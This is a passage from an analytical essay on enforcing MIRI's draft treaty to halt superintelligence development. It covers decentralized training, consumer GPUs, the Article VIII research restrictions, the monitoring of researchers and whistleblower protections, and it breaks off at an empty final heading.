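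By December 2025, the three largest models trained from scratch over the ordinary internet were Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, with 10 billion weights; Pluralis Research's Protocol Model, with 8 billion; and Nous Research's Consilience, with 40 billion. Each took between 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> and 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute used to train the largest models of the time, such as xAI's Grok 4. INTELLECT-1 was about as capable as a small Qwen model that Alibaba had trained with similar compute around the same time, which suggests that spreading out the training did not make it much less capable.

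A larger model, with 72 billion weights, was still in training that December on Templar, the largest active network that Epoch AI found. Templar's effective speed was 9 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second, equal to about 900 H100s running at half their peak. One of Microsoft's new data centers was about 300 times faster, but Templar could still perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 13 days.

Developers have also post-trained models on computers connected over the internet. Post-training suits scattered computers better because, in reinforcement learning, much of the work is running the model to produce attempts at a problem, and the computers doing this need little contact with one another. Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines to post-train INTELLECT-2 from an existing model with 32 billion weights. The machines producing the attempts used four times as much compute as those updating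 the weights.

The compute used in training runs over the internet had grown about 600,000-fold since 2020, or roughly 20-fold a year, while the compute used in the largest conventional runs was growing about fivefold a year. If both trends continued, the internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts this will happen this decade, because the networks would struggle to attract enough hardware. Based on comparisons with Folding@home and Bitcoin, whose network uses equipment worth about $30 billion, it concludes that the training networks could grow by a factor of between 30 and 3,000. Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, agrees that internet runs will probably never use more compute than centralized ones, but says there are major policy implications if many more developers can build capable models.

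Because a blocking mandate would freeze the frontier, its enforcer would care about the absolute size of a hidden run. Distance from the frontier matters most to companies competing to build the best model. The three internet runs of 2025 were already close to the limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and all were large enough to need approval from American and Chinese inspectors under the MIRI draft. At 20-fold annual growth, the largest would have passed the limit about two months later. A network as fast as Folding@home at its peak could perform about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 100 days, twenty times the limit.

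The draft forbids such runs because it counts computers that work together over a network as one cluster, but enforcing that rule is harder. A network of volunteers has to recruit in public, so inspectors would probably learn about it, but to stop it they might have to reach participants in dozens of countries. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls this the "no off-switch problem", since a peer-to-peer network has no central operator that a regulator could order to shut it down. MIRI's own follow-up study, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), accepts that developers could arrange their hardware to escape registration and says that regulations must be designed with this in mind.

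Large companies also spread training over several sites, but this is much less of a problem for the enforcer. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) treats it as a separate development and gives Google's Gemini as an example. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites. Each site would need more than 800 megawatts, making it easy to see from a satellite, and would belong to a company that a government can inspect.

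### Running a frontier model at home

Running a finished model takes far less computing power than training it, so the ability to run models has reached consumers much sooner. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that one Nvidia RTX 5090, a gaming card that cost less than $2,500, could run models that matched the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, OpenAI's o1 scored 75% in December 2024. Seven months later, LG's EXAONE 4.0, which is small enough to run on the card, scored 74%. Epoch AI cautions that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular tests, so the lag in practical use may be longer.

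More recent figures cover open-weight models of any size, most of which are too large for a gaming card. Epoch AI found that the best of them trailed the best closed models by an average of four months from January to May 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the October gap in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. In *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) predicts that a model running on a single RTX 5090 will match GLM 5.2, a large open-weight model, in roughly 18 months. This is one practitioner's forecast, and it implies a longer lag than Epoch AI measured in 2025.

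The owner of a gaming card still cannot train a frontier model. At a third of the speed of an H100, a card would need almost a century to perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Running last year's best model at home is therefore harmless to a mandate that restricts only training. Running models at home becomes dangerous if a finished model can do AI research well enough to help build a superintelligence. If developers released the weights of such a model, a version that runs on gaming cards might follow within a year, based on Epoch AI's 2025 figures. Inspecting data centers would then no longer be enough to control its use.

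### The choices if small hardware becomes enough

Scher and colleagues expect that consumer computers will eventually become dangerous if algorithmic progress continues at its historical rate. When MIRI's Technical Governance Team explained the draft's thresholds, one reader commented on an extreme case in which 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP is enough for a superintelligence. One H100 could perform that many operations in a little over a day, and a gaming card a tenth as fast would need about 12 days. The reader thought this case was possible, but argued that nobody should adopt a plan that depends on enforcing such a low limit, because enforcement would be very impractical.

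An enforcer could respond by registering sales. Scher and colleagues considered a compulsory register for sales of more than one H100-equivalent but left it out of their proposal, partly because they expect few chips to be unaccounted for once inspectors have listed the larger clusters. Extending the register to gaming cards would add perhaps 200 million devices, many of which people have already bought or resold. Inspectors could use it to notice someone buying hundreds of cards, but not to learn what 10,000 owners with one card each were doing together. If a single card were enough for a project, the register could not help them narrow down which owners to investigate.

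Another option is to restrict what new consumer chips can do, using the kinds of limits that the draft allows in data centers. This would avoid surveillance of owners, but it would also make the chips worse at games and video editing, which rely on much the same arithmetic as AI. A more selective limit would have to recognise training and block only that. MIRI reports some promise here, since high-end GPUs behave differently under different workloads, but its research is about data center chips that inspectors can reach. Home users control their machines and may have a reason to disable the restriction. Existing chips would also remain unrestricted until they wore out.

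If neither measure were enough, the enforcer could monitor personal machines directly, using software that reports what each computer is running. This would put most of the world's households under inspection to find a handful of projects. Even a detector that wrongly flagged only one gaming card in 10,000 each year would leave inspectors with 20,000 innocent owners to investigate. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear whether anyone could monitor consumer computers, and that doing so is "certainly not morally desirable".

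They would rather stop the research that could make small hardware sufficient. Their draft restricts research on more efficient and decentralized training methods, and might later cover consumer hardware that is good at training AI. That would spare the public, but it would prohibit work that researchers pursue openly and for respectable reasons. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026), for example, aims to let networks of smaller actors train capable models on consumer-compatible devices so that a few large companies do not control AI. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* also mentions privacy benefits.

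Critics can reply that all four options show the mandate cannot stay narrow. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites one sceptic, Mueller, who calls AI compute "just distributed computing". He argues that governing it as a general capability would require controlling all distributed computing, which he considers unrealistic at best. This overstates the problem for now, because the record up to December 2025 suggests that networks can gather only a tiny fraction of the world's devices and that frontier training still happens in large data centers. But the same paper warns that if distributed training keeps growing, large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade, whereas a halt might have to last several decades.

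Scher and colleagues at MIRI agree with their critics that controls on large clusters will not be enough if methods keep improving, and neither side wants inspectors in people's homes. The critics can conclude that nobody should attempt the mandate. Scher and colleagues conclude that governments have to restrict research early, because once a method for training a dangerous AI on a gaming card is public, the enforcer can only monitor the cards or give up.

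## Which research a ban would have to cover

A government that wants to stop research before small hardware becomes dangerous must specify which research to stop. Article VIII of the MIRI draft restricts only research that would materially advance progress toward superintelligence or undermine the treaty's inspections. Scher and colleagues want these restrictions to be as narrow as possible. How narrow they can be depends on whether officials can recognise dangerous research before anyone knows what it will lead to.

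### What Article VIII restricts

Article VIII restricts four kinds of research. The first is any improvement in training that would significantly raise the capabilities of general-purpose AI or dramatically reduce the compute it needs. The others are decentralized training that could produce a superintelligence outside monitored facilities, advances in making AI chips, and the design of faster or more efficient chips. Restricting the two kinds of chip research protects the controls on hardware. If someone found a way to make AI chips outside today's few factories, inspectors could no longer track them all. A data center with more efficient chips would use less electricity and be easier to hide.

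A division of the treaty's technical body, with a representative from every member state, would classify each restricted activity as either controlled or banned. Governments would monitor controlled research and open it to the division for review. They would have to prevent banned research, and could not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish it, or supply chips for it. Scher and colleagues made this list long so that nobody could escape the ban by dividing a project between countries, such as by having a company in one country hire someone in another to operate chips somewhere else.

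Research on specific applications would stay legal as long as it does not advance general cognitive abilities. The draft gives medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for particular tasks as examples.

A broader version, *Article VIII*, is on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who is also at MIRI.

| Subject | MIRI draft | If Anyone Builds It |
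|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Restricts significant gains in capability and dramatic savings in compute | Restricts any gain in capability or efficiency |
| Decentralized training | Restricts methods that could produce superintelligence outside monitored facilities or evade the training limits | Restricts all such methods, and methods optimised for consumer hardware |
| AI other than machine learning | Restricts research that materially advances toward superintelligence | Restricts all research |
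| Making and designing AI chips | Restricts advances | Restricts advances |
| Specific applications | Exempts them unless they advance general abilities | Has no exemption in this article |

If officials applied the words "significant" and "dramatic" strictly, they would miss much of the progress that worries Scher and colleagues. Twenty improvements that each cut the compute needed for some ability by a little over 5% would together cut it to a third, which is a normal year's progress by the estimate Scher and colleagues use. None of the twenty is dramatic, but the book's wording would cover them all, along with every student project that makes a language model slightly better. Scher and colleagues write in their commentary that the prohibition would need to cover all research that might make AIs more capable or more efficient to train, which is broader than their treaty text and close to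 the book's version.

The boundary could also move quickly, because the head of the technical body could change it in an emergency, as with the training limits. After thirty days, the United States and China would both have to agree to keep the change. In *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, a council of 15 states would decide instead, by majority vote if it could not reach consensus within 24 hours. Under either procedure, a project could become illegal while it was under way.

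### The approved-technique list

For medium-sized training runs, the draft avoids some of these difficulties by listing what is allowed. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP may use only methods on an "AI Technique Whitelist", and inspectors would check the training code against it before approving a run. The list would cover a model's design, the procedure that adjusts its weights, the selection or generation of its training data, and the division of work between chips. Inspectors would only have to check whether a new method was on the list, not judge how dangerous it was. Finding an unlisted method would give them evidence that somebody had done restricted research.

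The list would do more to stop people from using new methods than from discovering them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites an analysis of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developing about half of them took fewer than 8 H100-equivalents, or around 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP. That is a tenth of the compute at which the list starts to apply. Eight H100s running at half their peak 8-bit speed could perform that many operations in about a day and a half, and the draft would leave a cluster of that size unmonitored. But a secret project that found a better method on such a cluster could not use it openly in a large data center. It would need large hidden clusters, which are easier to find than small ones.

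Rules about data are harder to write than rules about code. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests limiting how much AI-generated text developers may use, which models may produce it or which subjects it may cover. But a publisher that compiles thousands of worked mathematics problems for schools also produces good training data.

The list would not cover methods that leave a model's weights unchanged, such as better prompts. Programmers would not need approval to write software that makes an existing model reason for longer or check its own answers. Scher and colleagues count better inference as algorithmic progress and worry about large advances in it, but Article VIII refers only to training methods. To close this gap, an enforcer would have to regulate how programmers use finished models, and far more people do that than train them.

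### Testing the boundary in neighbouring fields

Many of the ideas behind today's AI came from research that would not have looked dangerous. In 1951, the statisticians Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro showed how to solve an equation from noisy measurements by making many small corrections. Neural networks learn by a descendant of this method, but no narrow rule about AI would have covered the original. Such a rule might have covered Adam, a procedure for adjusting a model's weights that Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba published in 2014. They tested it on small models, including some that recognised handwritten digits, and developers later used it to train large language models. An official in 2014 would have had to foresee that use to call the improvement significant. A rule could cover new training procedures for neural networks and leave the rest of optimisation and statistics alone, but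 it would then miss future work like Robbins and Monro's.

Compiler research and similar work on software can make training faster without reducing the number of operations. In 2022 researchers published FlashAttention, a program that carries out a central step of the transformer while moving less data to and from the chip's memory. They reported training GPT-2, a small language model, up to three times as fast as with a widely used software library. It is unclear whether Article VIII would cover this work, because FlashAttention shortens training without reducing the FLOP used. The enforcer can probably permit such work without much risk, because the calculation behind the 16-chip limit already assumes that chips run at half their peak speed. Software that only uses the chips more fully could therefore at most halve the two years needed for a banned run.

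Numerical methods can let chips compute faster by using less exact numbers. Around 1950, mathematicians described one such method, stochastic rounding, in which a computer rounds numbers up or down at random so that the errors tend to cancel out. In 2015 researchers at IBM used it to train neural networks with 16-bit numbers. A narrow rule might have stopped the IBM experiment, but the rounding method was already public and is also useful in weather simulation.

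Restrictions on semiconductor physics would be much broader. In the late 1990s a group led by Chenming Hu at Berkeley developed the FinFET, a transistor with a raised fin that leaks less current than a flat one of the same size. The H100 uses FinFETs, as do the processors in many phones and laptops. Article VIII would restrict a comparable advance today, because it covers improvements in making AI-relevant chips or their components even if nobody intends them for AI. A narrower rule could cover only features that distinguish AI chips, such as stacked memory and circuits for multiplying matrices, but it would permit better transistors, which would also make AI chips faster. Scher and colleagues hope the restrictions will do negligible damage outside AI, but that seems unlikely for chipmaking.

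Discoveries in neuroscience can take decades to influence AI. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex of cats that respond to edges at particular angles. Their work inspired convolutional networks, which search for the same small patterns across a whole image. In 2012 one of these networks, AlexNet, trained on two gaming cards and won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, which led many researchers to turn to neural networks. A narrow rule would probably have missed both the research on cats and AlexNet. Scher and colleagues themselves give image recognition as an example of obviously safe software that a treaty shouldn't cover.

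Brain mapping may also influence AI. In 2024 researchers published a wiring diagram of a fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, and another team used the wiring of the fly's visual system to build an artificial network that detects motion. A rule about general-purpose AI would cover neither project, though either might contain an idea that later improves such AI.

An example from cognitive science is even closer to today's language models. Jeffrey Elman, who studied how people learn language, trained a small network to predict the next word in simple sentences. In 1990 he reported that it had learned to group nouns and verbs separately, although nobody had labelled them. Language models now learn from the same task on a much larger scale. A narrow rule would not have covered Elman's work, because his network was tiny and he wanted to explain human language. A rule broad enough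 to cover it would also cover most computer models of human learning.

The conflict is sharpest for alignment research, because the halt is supposed to give people time to do it. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions only after years of successful alignment research. But this research can also make AI more capable. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI from people's judgments about which of two behaviours was better. OpenAI later used the approach to make GPT-3 follow instructions. People preferred the resulting model's answers to the original GPT-3's, even when the new model had less than a hundredth as many weights. Officials would probably have classed this as a significant gain in capability, but the 2017 experiments used simple games and simulated robots and might have seemed harmless.

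Interpretability research, which studies how models work internally, has the same problem. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic described parts of a transformer that let it continue a pattern from earlier in a text. Later that year, a Stanford group used tests of this ability to design a more efficient alternative to the transformer's central mechanism. A narrow rule could restrict the new design while permitting the discovery that helped its inventors, but by then the discovery would be public.

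Article VIII does not mention alignment among its examples of permitted work, and the exemption for specific applications hardly fits research on general systems. If the division bans alignment research that might raise capabilities, it will slow the work needed to end the halt, but permitting this research will sometimes speed up AI. The division could class the work as controlled and keep some of the results secret. Other researchers then couldn't check those results, which is a serious drawback when governments must decide whether a superintelligence would be safe.

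In an online discussion of the draft, a reader summed up Article VIII as a committee that decides what counts as AGI research and bans it. The reader suggested tests the committee could use, such as requiring researchers to name the specific task they wanted to solve, or banning any system that still worked well when copied into another field. One of the drafters replied that they did not yet have good answers about the details, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* also leaves the question open.

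The reader's two tests would have given different answers about the transformer. Its inventors designed it in 2017 to translate text, so they could easily have named a specific task. They would have failed the copying test because the design also works for many other tasks, but officials could have learned this only after someone built it and tried it on those tasks.

### Keeping the list open to other kinds of AI

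The MIRI draft lets the technical body extend the restrictions to other fields if research in them seems likely to lead to superintelligence. These fields include brain-inspired AI, connectomics (mapping the connections between neurons), genetic algorithms that improve programs through variation and selection, and older kinds of AI that follow handwritten rules. Scher and colleagues fear that a treaty covering only machine learning would encourage people to pursue superintelligence by methods it doesn't cover. They also expect these methods to need much less compute, so limits on chips might not prevent their use.

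Definitions that fit one generation of AI can soon become outdated. *If Anyone Builds It* mentions AlphaGo, which played the board game Go. It was a leading system in 2016, but it does not fit neatly into today's sequence of pre-training, post-training and inference.

The open list weakens the draft's claim to be narrow. The restrictions might affect few people at first, but a neuroscientist could not be sure of still being exempt ten years later. The better the research went, the more likely officials would be to restrict it. Scher and colleagues accept that the ban may have to be somewhat broad within AI, but connectomics is mainly a branch of biology.

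The book's version is broader from the start, because it restricts all research into AI other than machine learning. Taken literally, that restriction could cover work on a better route planner for delivery vans, since route planning is a classic problem in older AI. The division might monitor such work instead of banning it, but it would still have to know about it.

### The arguments for and against restricting research

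Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to make a halt last. A limit on compute alone would weaken as methods improved. If governments banned only research, companies could still build larger data centers and train larger models with existing methods. Scher and colleagues also worry about sudden advances, and cite an estimate that the transformer alone saved as much compute as about two years of ordinary progress. They expect that large savings remain to be found, because people learn from far less data than today's AIs do.

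This is a strong argument that a halt lasting decades needs some restrictions on research. It leaves open where governments should draw the boundary, and the examples above suggest that any list limited to AI would miss some sources of future progress. But the enforcer would not have to stop every useful discovery. Hubel and Wiesel's work affected AI only after other people had turned it into a method for training networks, and a narrow ban would cover that later work. Such a ban could slow progress considerably while leaving neuroscience and statistics alone. It would become less effective if AI systems could use a few chips to turn ideas from other fields into training methods.

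The main objection is to *prior restraint*, which means blocking publication in advance rather than punishing harm afterwards. Officials would have to decide what research might lead to, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* concedes that this is inherently difficult. The paper also warns that bad actors could misuse the system for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, and that well-meaning governments could apply it badly. Secrecy would make such mistakes hard to correct, because the people best able to show that a banned result was harmless would not be allowed to read it. The committee could also restrict too little. The reader who proposed tests for it expected strong pressure on it to restrict less, and thought it could easily pretend to have drawn a good boundary.

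Governments could reduce the burden by reviewing only organisations and researchers whose work is close to what is banned. They would submit their plans before starting and their results before publishing. Universities already review experiments on human subjects in advance, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests using AI to speed up the process. Advance review would mainly prevent people from doing banned research by accident. Computer scientists would also have to change their habits, because they often share code publicly while still working on it.

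### What earlier restrictions achieved

*What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) calls the idea of banning AI research "only a little crazy" because governments have restricted other research before. The most extreme example is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Under its "born secret" doctrine, information about designing nuclear weapons and producing their fuel was secret by default, even if a private citizen worked it out alone. The government had to relax this doctrine in 1954 so that companies could build a civilian nuclear industry.

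In 1979 the government used the doctrine against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to publish an article by Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had pieced the explanation together from public sources and interviews. A federal judge blocked publication for about six months, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information. No higher court ruled, so it remains unclear whether the doctrine is constitutional. The case also shows that a court can stop one publisher without keeping the information secret. Readers of the article still needed plutonium or enriched uranium to build a bomb, and both are hard to obtain. Someone with a published method for training a dangerous AI on a few chips would have much less to acquire.

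Cryptography is a closer parallel, because anyone with a computer can use a published method. Until 1996 the US government classed it as a defence article, like a weapon, and tried to control its export. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, challenged the rules in *Bernstein v. United States*. A federal appeals court agreed with him in 1999, but then withdrew its opinion. People often cite the case as proof that code is protected speech, though Scher points out that it is not a strong binding precedent. By the time of the ruling, people around the world could already download strong encryption. The restrictions had inconvenienced companies and academics who obeyed the law but had not kept the methods from spreading.

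The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the US government forbid inventors to disclose or use an invention described in a patent application. Officials have issued hundreds of secrecy orders for cryptography. Inventors who want a patent must first show their work to the government. A ban on AI research would lack that advantage, because researchers can post a new method online without submitting it for review.

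Governments can also withdraw support for research without banning it. In 2014 the United States paused federal funding for some gain-of-function experiments on pathogens, and Scher notes that people often mistake this for a ban on the research. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could likewise begin by restricting the funding and publication of AI research. This might work well on universities but less well on AI companies, which can pay for their own experiments and already keep many of their methods secret.

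Scientists have sometimes set limits on their own research. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists drew up voluntary guidelines for combining DNA from different organisms. The guidelines ruled out some especially dangerous experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms, and allowed others with safety measures. The biologists had two advantages over a future AI committee. They could describe the worst experiments fairly precisely, and the industry that would profit from the work hardly existed. Genentech, an early company based on the technique, was founded in 1976. AI companies already earn billions of dollars from the kind of research that Article VIII would restrict.

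These precedents suggest that governments can persuade or compel most law-abiding institutions to stop certain research, but struggle to contain a result once somebody outside those institutions has it. Under the treaty, the United States and China would also each have to convince the other that its scientists had really stopped, which Scher calls one of the weak points of the plan. The precedents offer less help with this problem, because neither the American secrecy laws nor the biologists at Asilomar had to reassure a rival.

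## Monitoring researchers and small teams

The United States and China have to agree on whose work to check before they can convince each other that their scientists have stopped. Scher and colleagues think it may be feasible to track a significant fraction of the world's top AI researchers, because there are few of them. But a much larger group could learn to do the same work.

### Whom inspectors would watch

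The commentary on the MIRI draft gives five estimates, which differ by a factor of about 100,000 from smallest to largest.

| Group | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People critical to frontier AI | Hundreds | A common belief, plus one laboratory head's guess |
| Technical staff at top AI companies | About 5,000 | Contributor lists for six models, rounded up |
| People who attend top AI conferences | About 70,000 | No calculation given |
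| Employees of AI hardware companies | About 1 million | Headcounts of ten companies |
| People with basic technical AI knowledge | Millions to tens of millions | Users of AI websites and courses |

The laboratory head was David Luan of Amazon, who said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people to build a frontier model "with a giant dollar amount of compute". Many more people can make a useful discovery. Scher and his co-authors based their estimate of 5,000 on the contributors named for models such as GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3. They counted 2,708 and nearly doubled that number because companies such as Anthropic and xAI do not publish full lists.

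The hardware figure is a poor guide to whom to monitor because Samsung and Huawei, which also make phones and many other products, account for more than half of it. Scher and colleagues think the crucial hardware researchers may number only a few thousand, and that monitoring the companies would be cheaper than monitoring the individuals. For the largest group, they cite 8 million users of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and 4.8 million students who have taken one popular online course.

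*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* gives tens of thousands of people as a reasonable overall estimate. That is few enough for an agency to keep a file on each person. But the agency would have to update its records as students graduated, and add neuroscientists if the treaty's technical body extended the ban to brain-inspired AI.

### What Articles IX and X allow

Under Article IX of the draft, each government would assign a domestic agency to get to know researchers who work close to the banned areas, explain the rules to them and punish violations. Scher and colleagues say the penalties may need to be severe, and suggest governments might treat a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. The agency would also run a secure channel for researchers who make a banned discovery by accident.

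Other governments would want to check compliance themselves. American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to do banned research or now do closely related work, and the researcher's own government could supervise the interview to prevent misconduct. They could also track where these people work and place auditors in high-risk organisations, such as former AI companies. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has similarly kept permanent inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* proposes adding monitoring software on work computers, AI systems that screen research code for violations, and secure offices that ban personal devices.

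Article X deals with secret projects. It lets governments use their intelligence agencies to check on one another and forbids them to obstruct these checks. It also protects whistleblowers by banning retaliation, cancelling any confidentiality agreement that would silence them and requiring members to offer them and their families asylum or humanitarian protection. It does not require cash rewards. Scher and colleagues mention them as an option but warn that people may see them as paying citizens to betray their country. Cash rewards have worked in American finance, where the securities regulator gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

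Any member could also request a *challenge inspection* of a suspected site. If the treaty's Executive Council agreed unanimously, the host government would have 24 hours to let inspectors in, and in the meantime officials could watch the site and search anyone leaving. Each country could face at most 20 of these inspections a year, unless the Council changed the limit. Read literally, the unanimity rule would let the United States and China, as the Council's first members, veto inspections on their own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention does not let governments refuse challenge inspections, but no member has ever requested one.

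### Finding a state project

A secret state project with thousands of staff leaves many traces. Employment records might show that hundreds of experts had left their jobs without joining another known employer. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov guessed that the Americans were working on an atomic bomb because their leading physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. Interviews could reveal inconsistent cover stories, though the government could coach its scientists and would have an official in the room. Auditors would be less useful, because they work in organisations that have declared themselves.

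*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* says intelligence gathering and whistleblowers are probably the best ways to find covert projects. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) also recommends whistleblower programmes, because even a covert site with 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out with full confidence, although it would be difficult to hide.

The Soviet Union showed how long a state can keep research secret without such protections. When it signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, it was starting a massive expansion of its own programme, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. From 1974 the organisation Biopreparat ran much of the work under cover of the civilian microbiology industry. Times Higher Education's *Will plague and pox be the weapons of choice in future?* says estimates of the programme's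 staff at its height generally range from 25,000 to 60,000. Western governments were suspicious, especially after an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk in 1979, but Chas (2022) writes that the programme's full extent emerged only after defections. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, fled to Britain in 1989, and Biopreparat's deputy head, Ken Alibek, moved to the United States in 1992.

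The MIRI draft should do better than the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which gave nobody a right to inspect and offered defectors no protection. A secret AI project should also be easier to detect because it would need large numbers of chips, whereas a bioweapons laboratory can look like a vaccine plant. Still, the Soviet bioweapons program Biopreparat stayed hidden for fifteen years with a staff several times larger than the technical workforce of today's top AI companies. Many of those employees knew only their own part of the work. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear whether incentives for AI whistleblowers would overcome a major state's efforts to divide up information and secure its employees' loyalty. They suggest that all employees visit the inspectors for the same length of time, to hide who has talked.

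Asylum may matter more to potential whistleblowers than money. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) covers a random sample from public lists of notable whistleblowers. At least 87% apparently acted for moral reasons, though often for other reasons too. Only 13% reported anonymously, and four of the 30 received death threats. The sample leaves out everyone who stayed silent, so it cannot show how likely a given employee is to speak up. Scher and colleagues hope that people inside a secret project will report it because they fear superintelligence, but the project's managers can choose staff who don't fear it.

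### Finding a team of five

Most of these measures depend on the number of people involved. As a rough illustration, suppose that 25,000 people kept the Soviet secret for fifteen years before Pasechnik fled. That is one revealing defection in 375,000 years of work. If a treaty made people a hundred times more likely to talk, a project with 5,000 staff would on average stay secret for about nine months, and a team of five would stay secret for 750 years. (A single case cannot give a reliable rate, and five colleagues may quarrel or be careless. But the team has a thousand times fewer people who might talk.)

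Scher and colleagues expect a determined intelligence community to notice large efforts, but they admit that smaller ones are harder to detect. Work on a new kind of AI, for example, might involve only a few researchers and commonly available hardware. Five researchers could keep their ordinary jobs and work on the project at home, so employment records and office audits would not reveal it. Interviewers might never meet them, or might have no reason to doubt their answers, and nobody could request a challenge inspection without an address.

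*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* proposes some methods better suited to small groups. Undercover officers could pose as members of a secret project, offer researchers jobs, and ask chip owners to sell or rent them hardware. Investigators could look for researchers who publish banned results because they believe in the work. And since researchers usually keep notes on their experiments, searching their computers could yield good evidence if the police already had reason to be suspicious.

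The paper also suggests using lie detectors, perhaps to prompt further investigation. The CIA and the National Security Agency require polygraph tests for all their personnel, but scientists have not established that the tests are reliable for screening.

A ban could still achieve a lot without finding every team. By the paper's guess, making frontier research illegal would reduce total effort to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, because most people obey the law and investors would withdraw. For a workforce of 5,000, that would equal 50 to 500 full-time researchers. Small groups would probably also make slow progress unless they found an entirely new approach. The 1% to 10% figure is speculative, as the paper acknowledges, and 500 is about the number of people now critical to frontier AI.

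### Innocent people under suspicion

To catch small teams, an enforcer might screen everyone with relevant skills. Suppose that a check wrongly flags 1% of innocent people each year. Among N people, of whom v are violators, the share of flagged people who are guilty is

d × v / (d × v + 0.01 × (N − v))

where d is the share of violators that the check catches. The table assumes that there are ten violators in each group and, generously, that the check catches all of them. It also assumes that one investigator needs a month to clear each innocent person.

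| People screened | Innocent people flagged each year | Guilty share of those flagged | Investigators needed to clear the innocent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50 | 1 in 6 | 4 |
| 70,000 | 700 | 1 in 71 | 58 |
| 1 million | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 830 |
| 10 million | 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 8,300 |

A national police force can manage checks on 70,000 people. If it had to check 10 million, investigators would clear thousands of people before they reached a violator, and might grow careless by then. Checking only a short list of people might miss a team of five with no published work.

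If a second check also had a 1% error rate and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, only seven of the 700 innocent people would fail both. In practice the mistakes would often be related, since a researcher who buys gaming cards and works late at home may look suspicious on any check. Flagging only people who fail both checks would also let more violators through. If each check caught 80% of violators, only 64% would fail both.

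False suspicion would also accumulate. Over a twenty-year halt, a researcher with a 1% chance of being flagged each year would have about an 18% chance of being flagged at least once, which would affect nearly 13,000 of the 70,000. Many people might tolerate being flagged if it led only to a short conversation, but losing a job or being banned from travel would give talented people a strong reason to avoid any field near the boundary.

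### Paying experts to do permitted work

Governments can also try to reduce the number of violators. Scher and colleagues point to the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to create it in 1992 because they feared that unpaid Soviet weapons scientists would sell their skills abroad. According to a National Academies summary, the center's main objective was to give those scientists "opportunities to redirect their talents to peaceful activities".

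By 1999 the Moscow center and its sister center in Kyiv were funding more than 17,500 scientists, according to Government Executive's *Avoiding Armageddon* (1999). Funding them at home was also more practical than inviting them to America. Roald Sagdeev, a former head of the Soviet space research institute, told the magazine that Russia would never have let people in such sensitive areas work for the United States. A government might also obstruct AI researchers who sought asylum because it considered their work sensitive.

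Early reviews of the Moscow center were favourable. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of the International Science and Technology Center* (1996) concluded that it had improved international security, and Alessi and Lehman (1998), in *Science in the Pursuit of Peace*, credited it with keeping thousands of weapons scientists at home doing peaceful research. But it is hard to know how many would otherwise have worked for a hostile state. Owsiacki, an official at the Kyiv center, knew of no Ukrainian scientist who had emigrated to join a weapons programme. When asked how the center knew it was succeeding, he answered "We aren't spies" and added that the 11,000 scientists it had funded were still in Ukraine (Kyiv Post's *Program aims to reduce terrorist threat by funding former weapons scientists*), though this does not establish everything they worked on.

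AI researchers would be more expensive to redirect. The Moscow Times (2011) reported that foreign spending through the ISTC totalled $1 billion and that tens of thousands of experts had taken part. Even if only 20,000 took part, that is $50,000 each over the life of the programme, less than a leading AI researcher earns in a few months. Paying 5,000 such researchers $500,000 a year would cost $2.5 billion annually. This may be worth the money if it keeps most of them in permitted work, but it would not attract someone who believes that superintelligence will save humanity. Such a programme also needs a cooperative host government. Russia decided in 2010 to leave the ISTC, and by April 2011 officials were negotiating the closure of its Moscow headquarters.

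### The case for watching everyone

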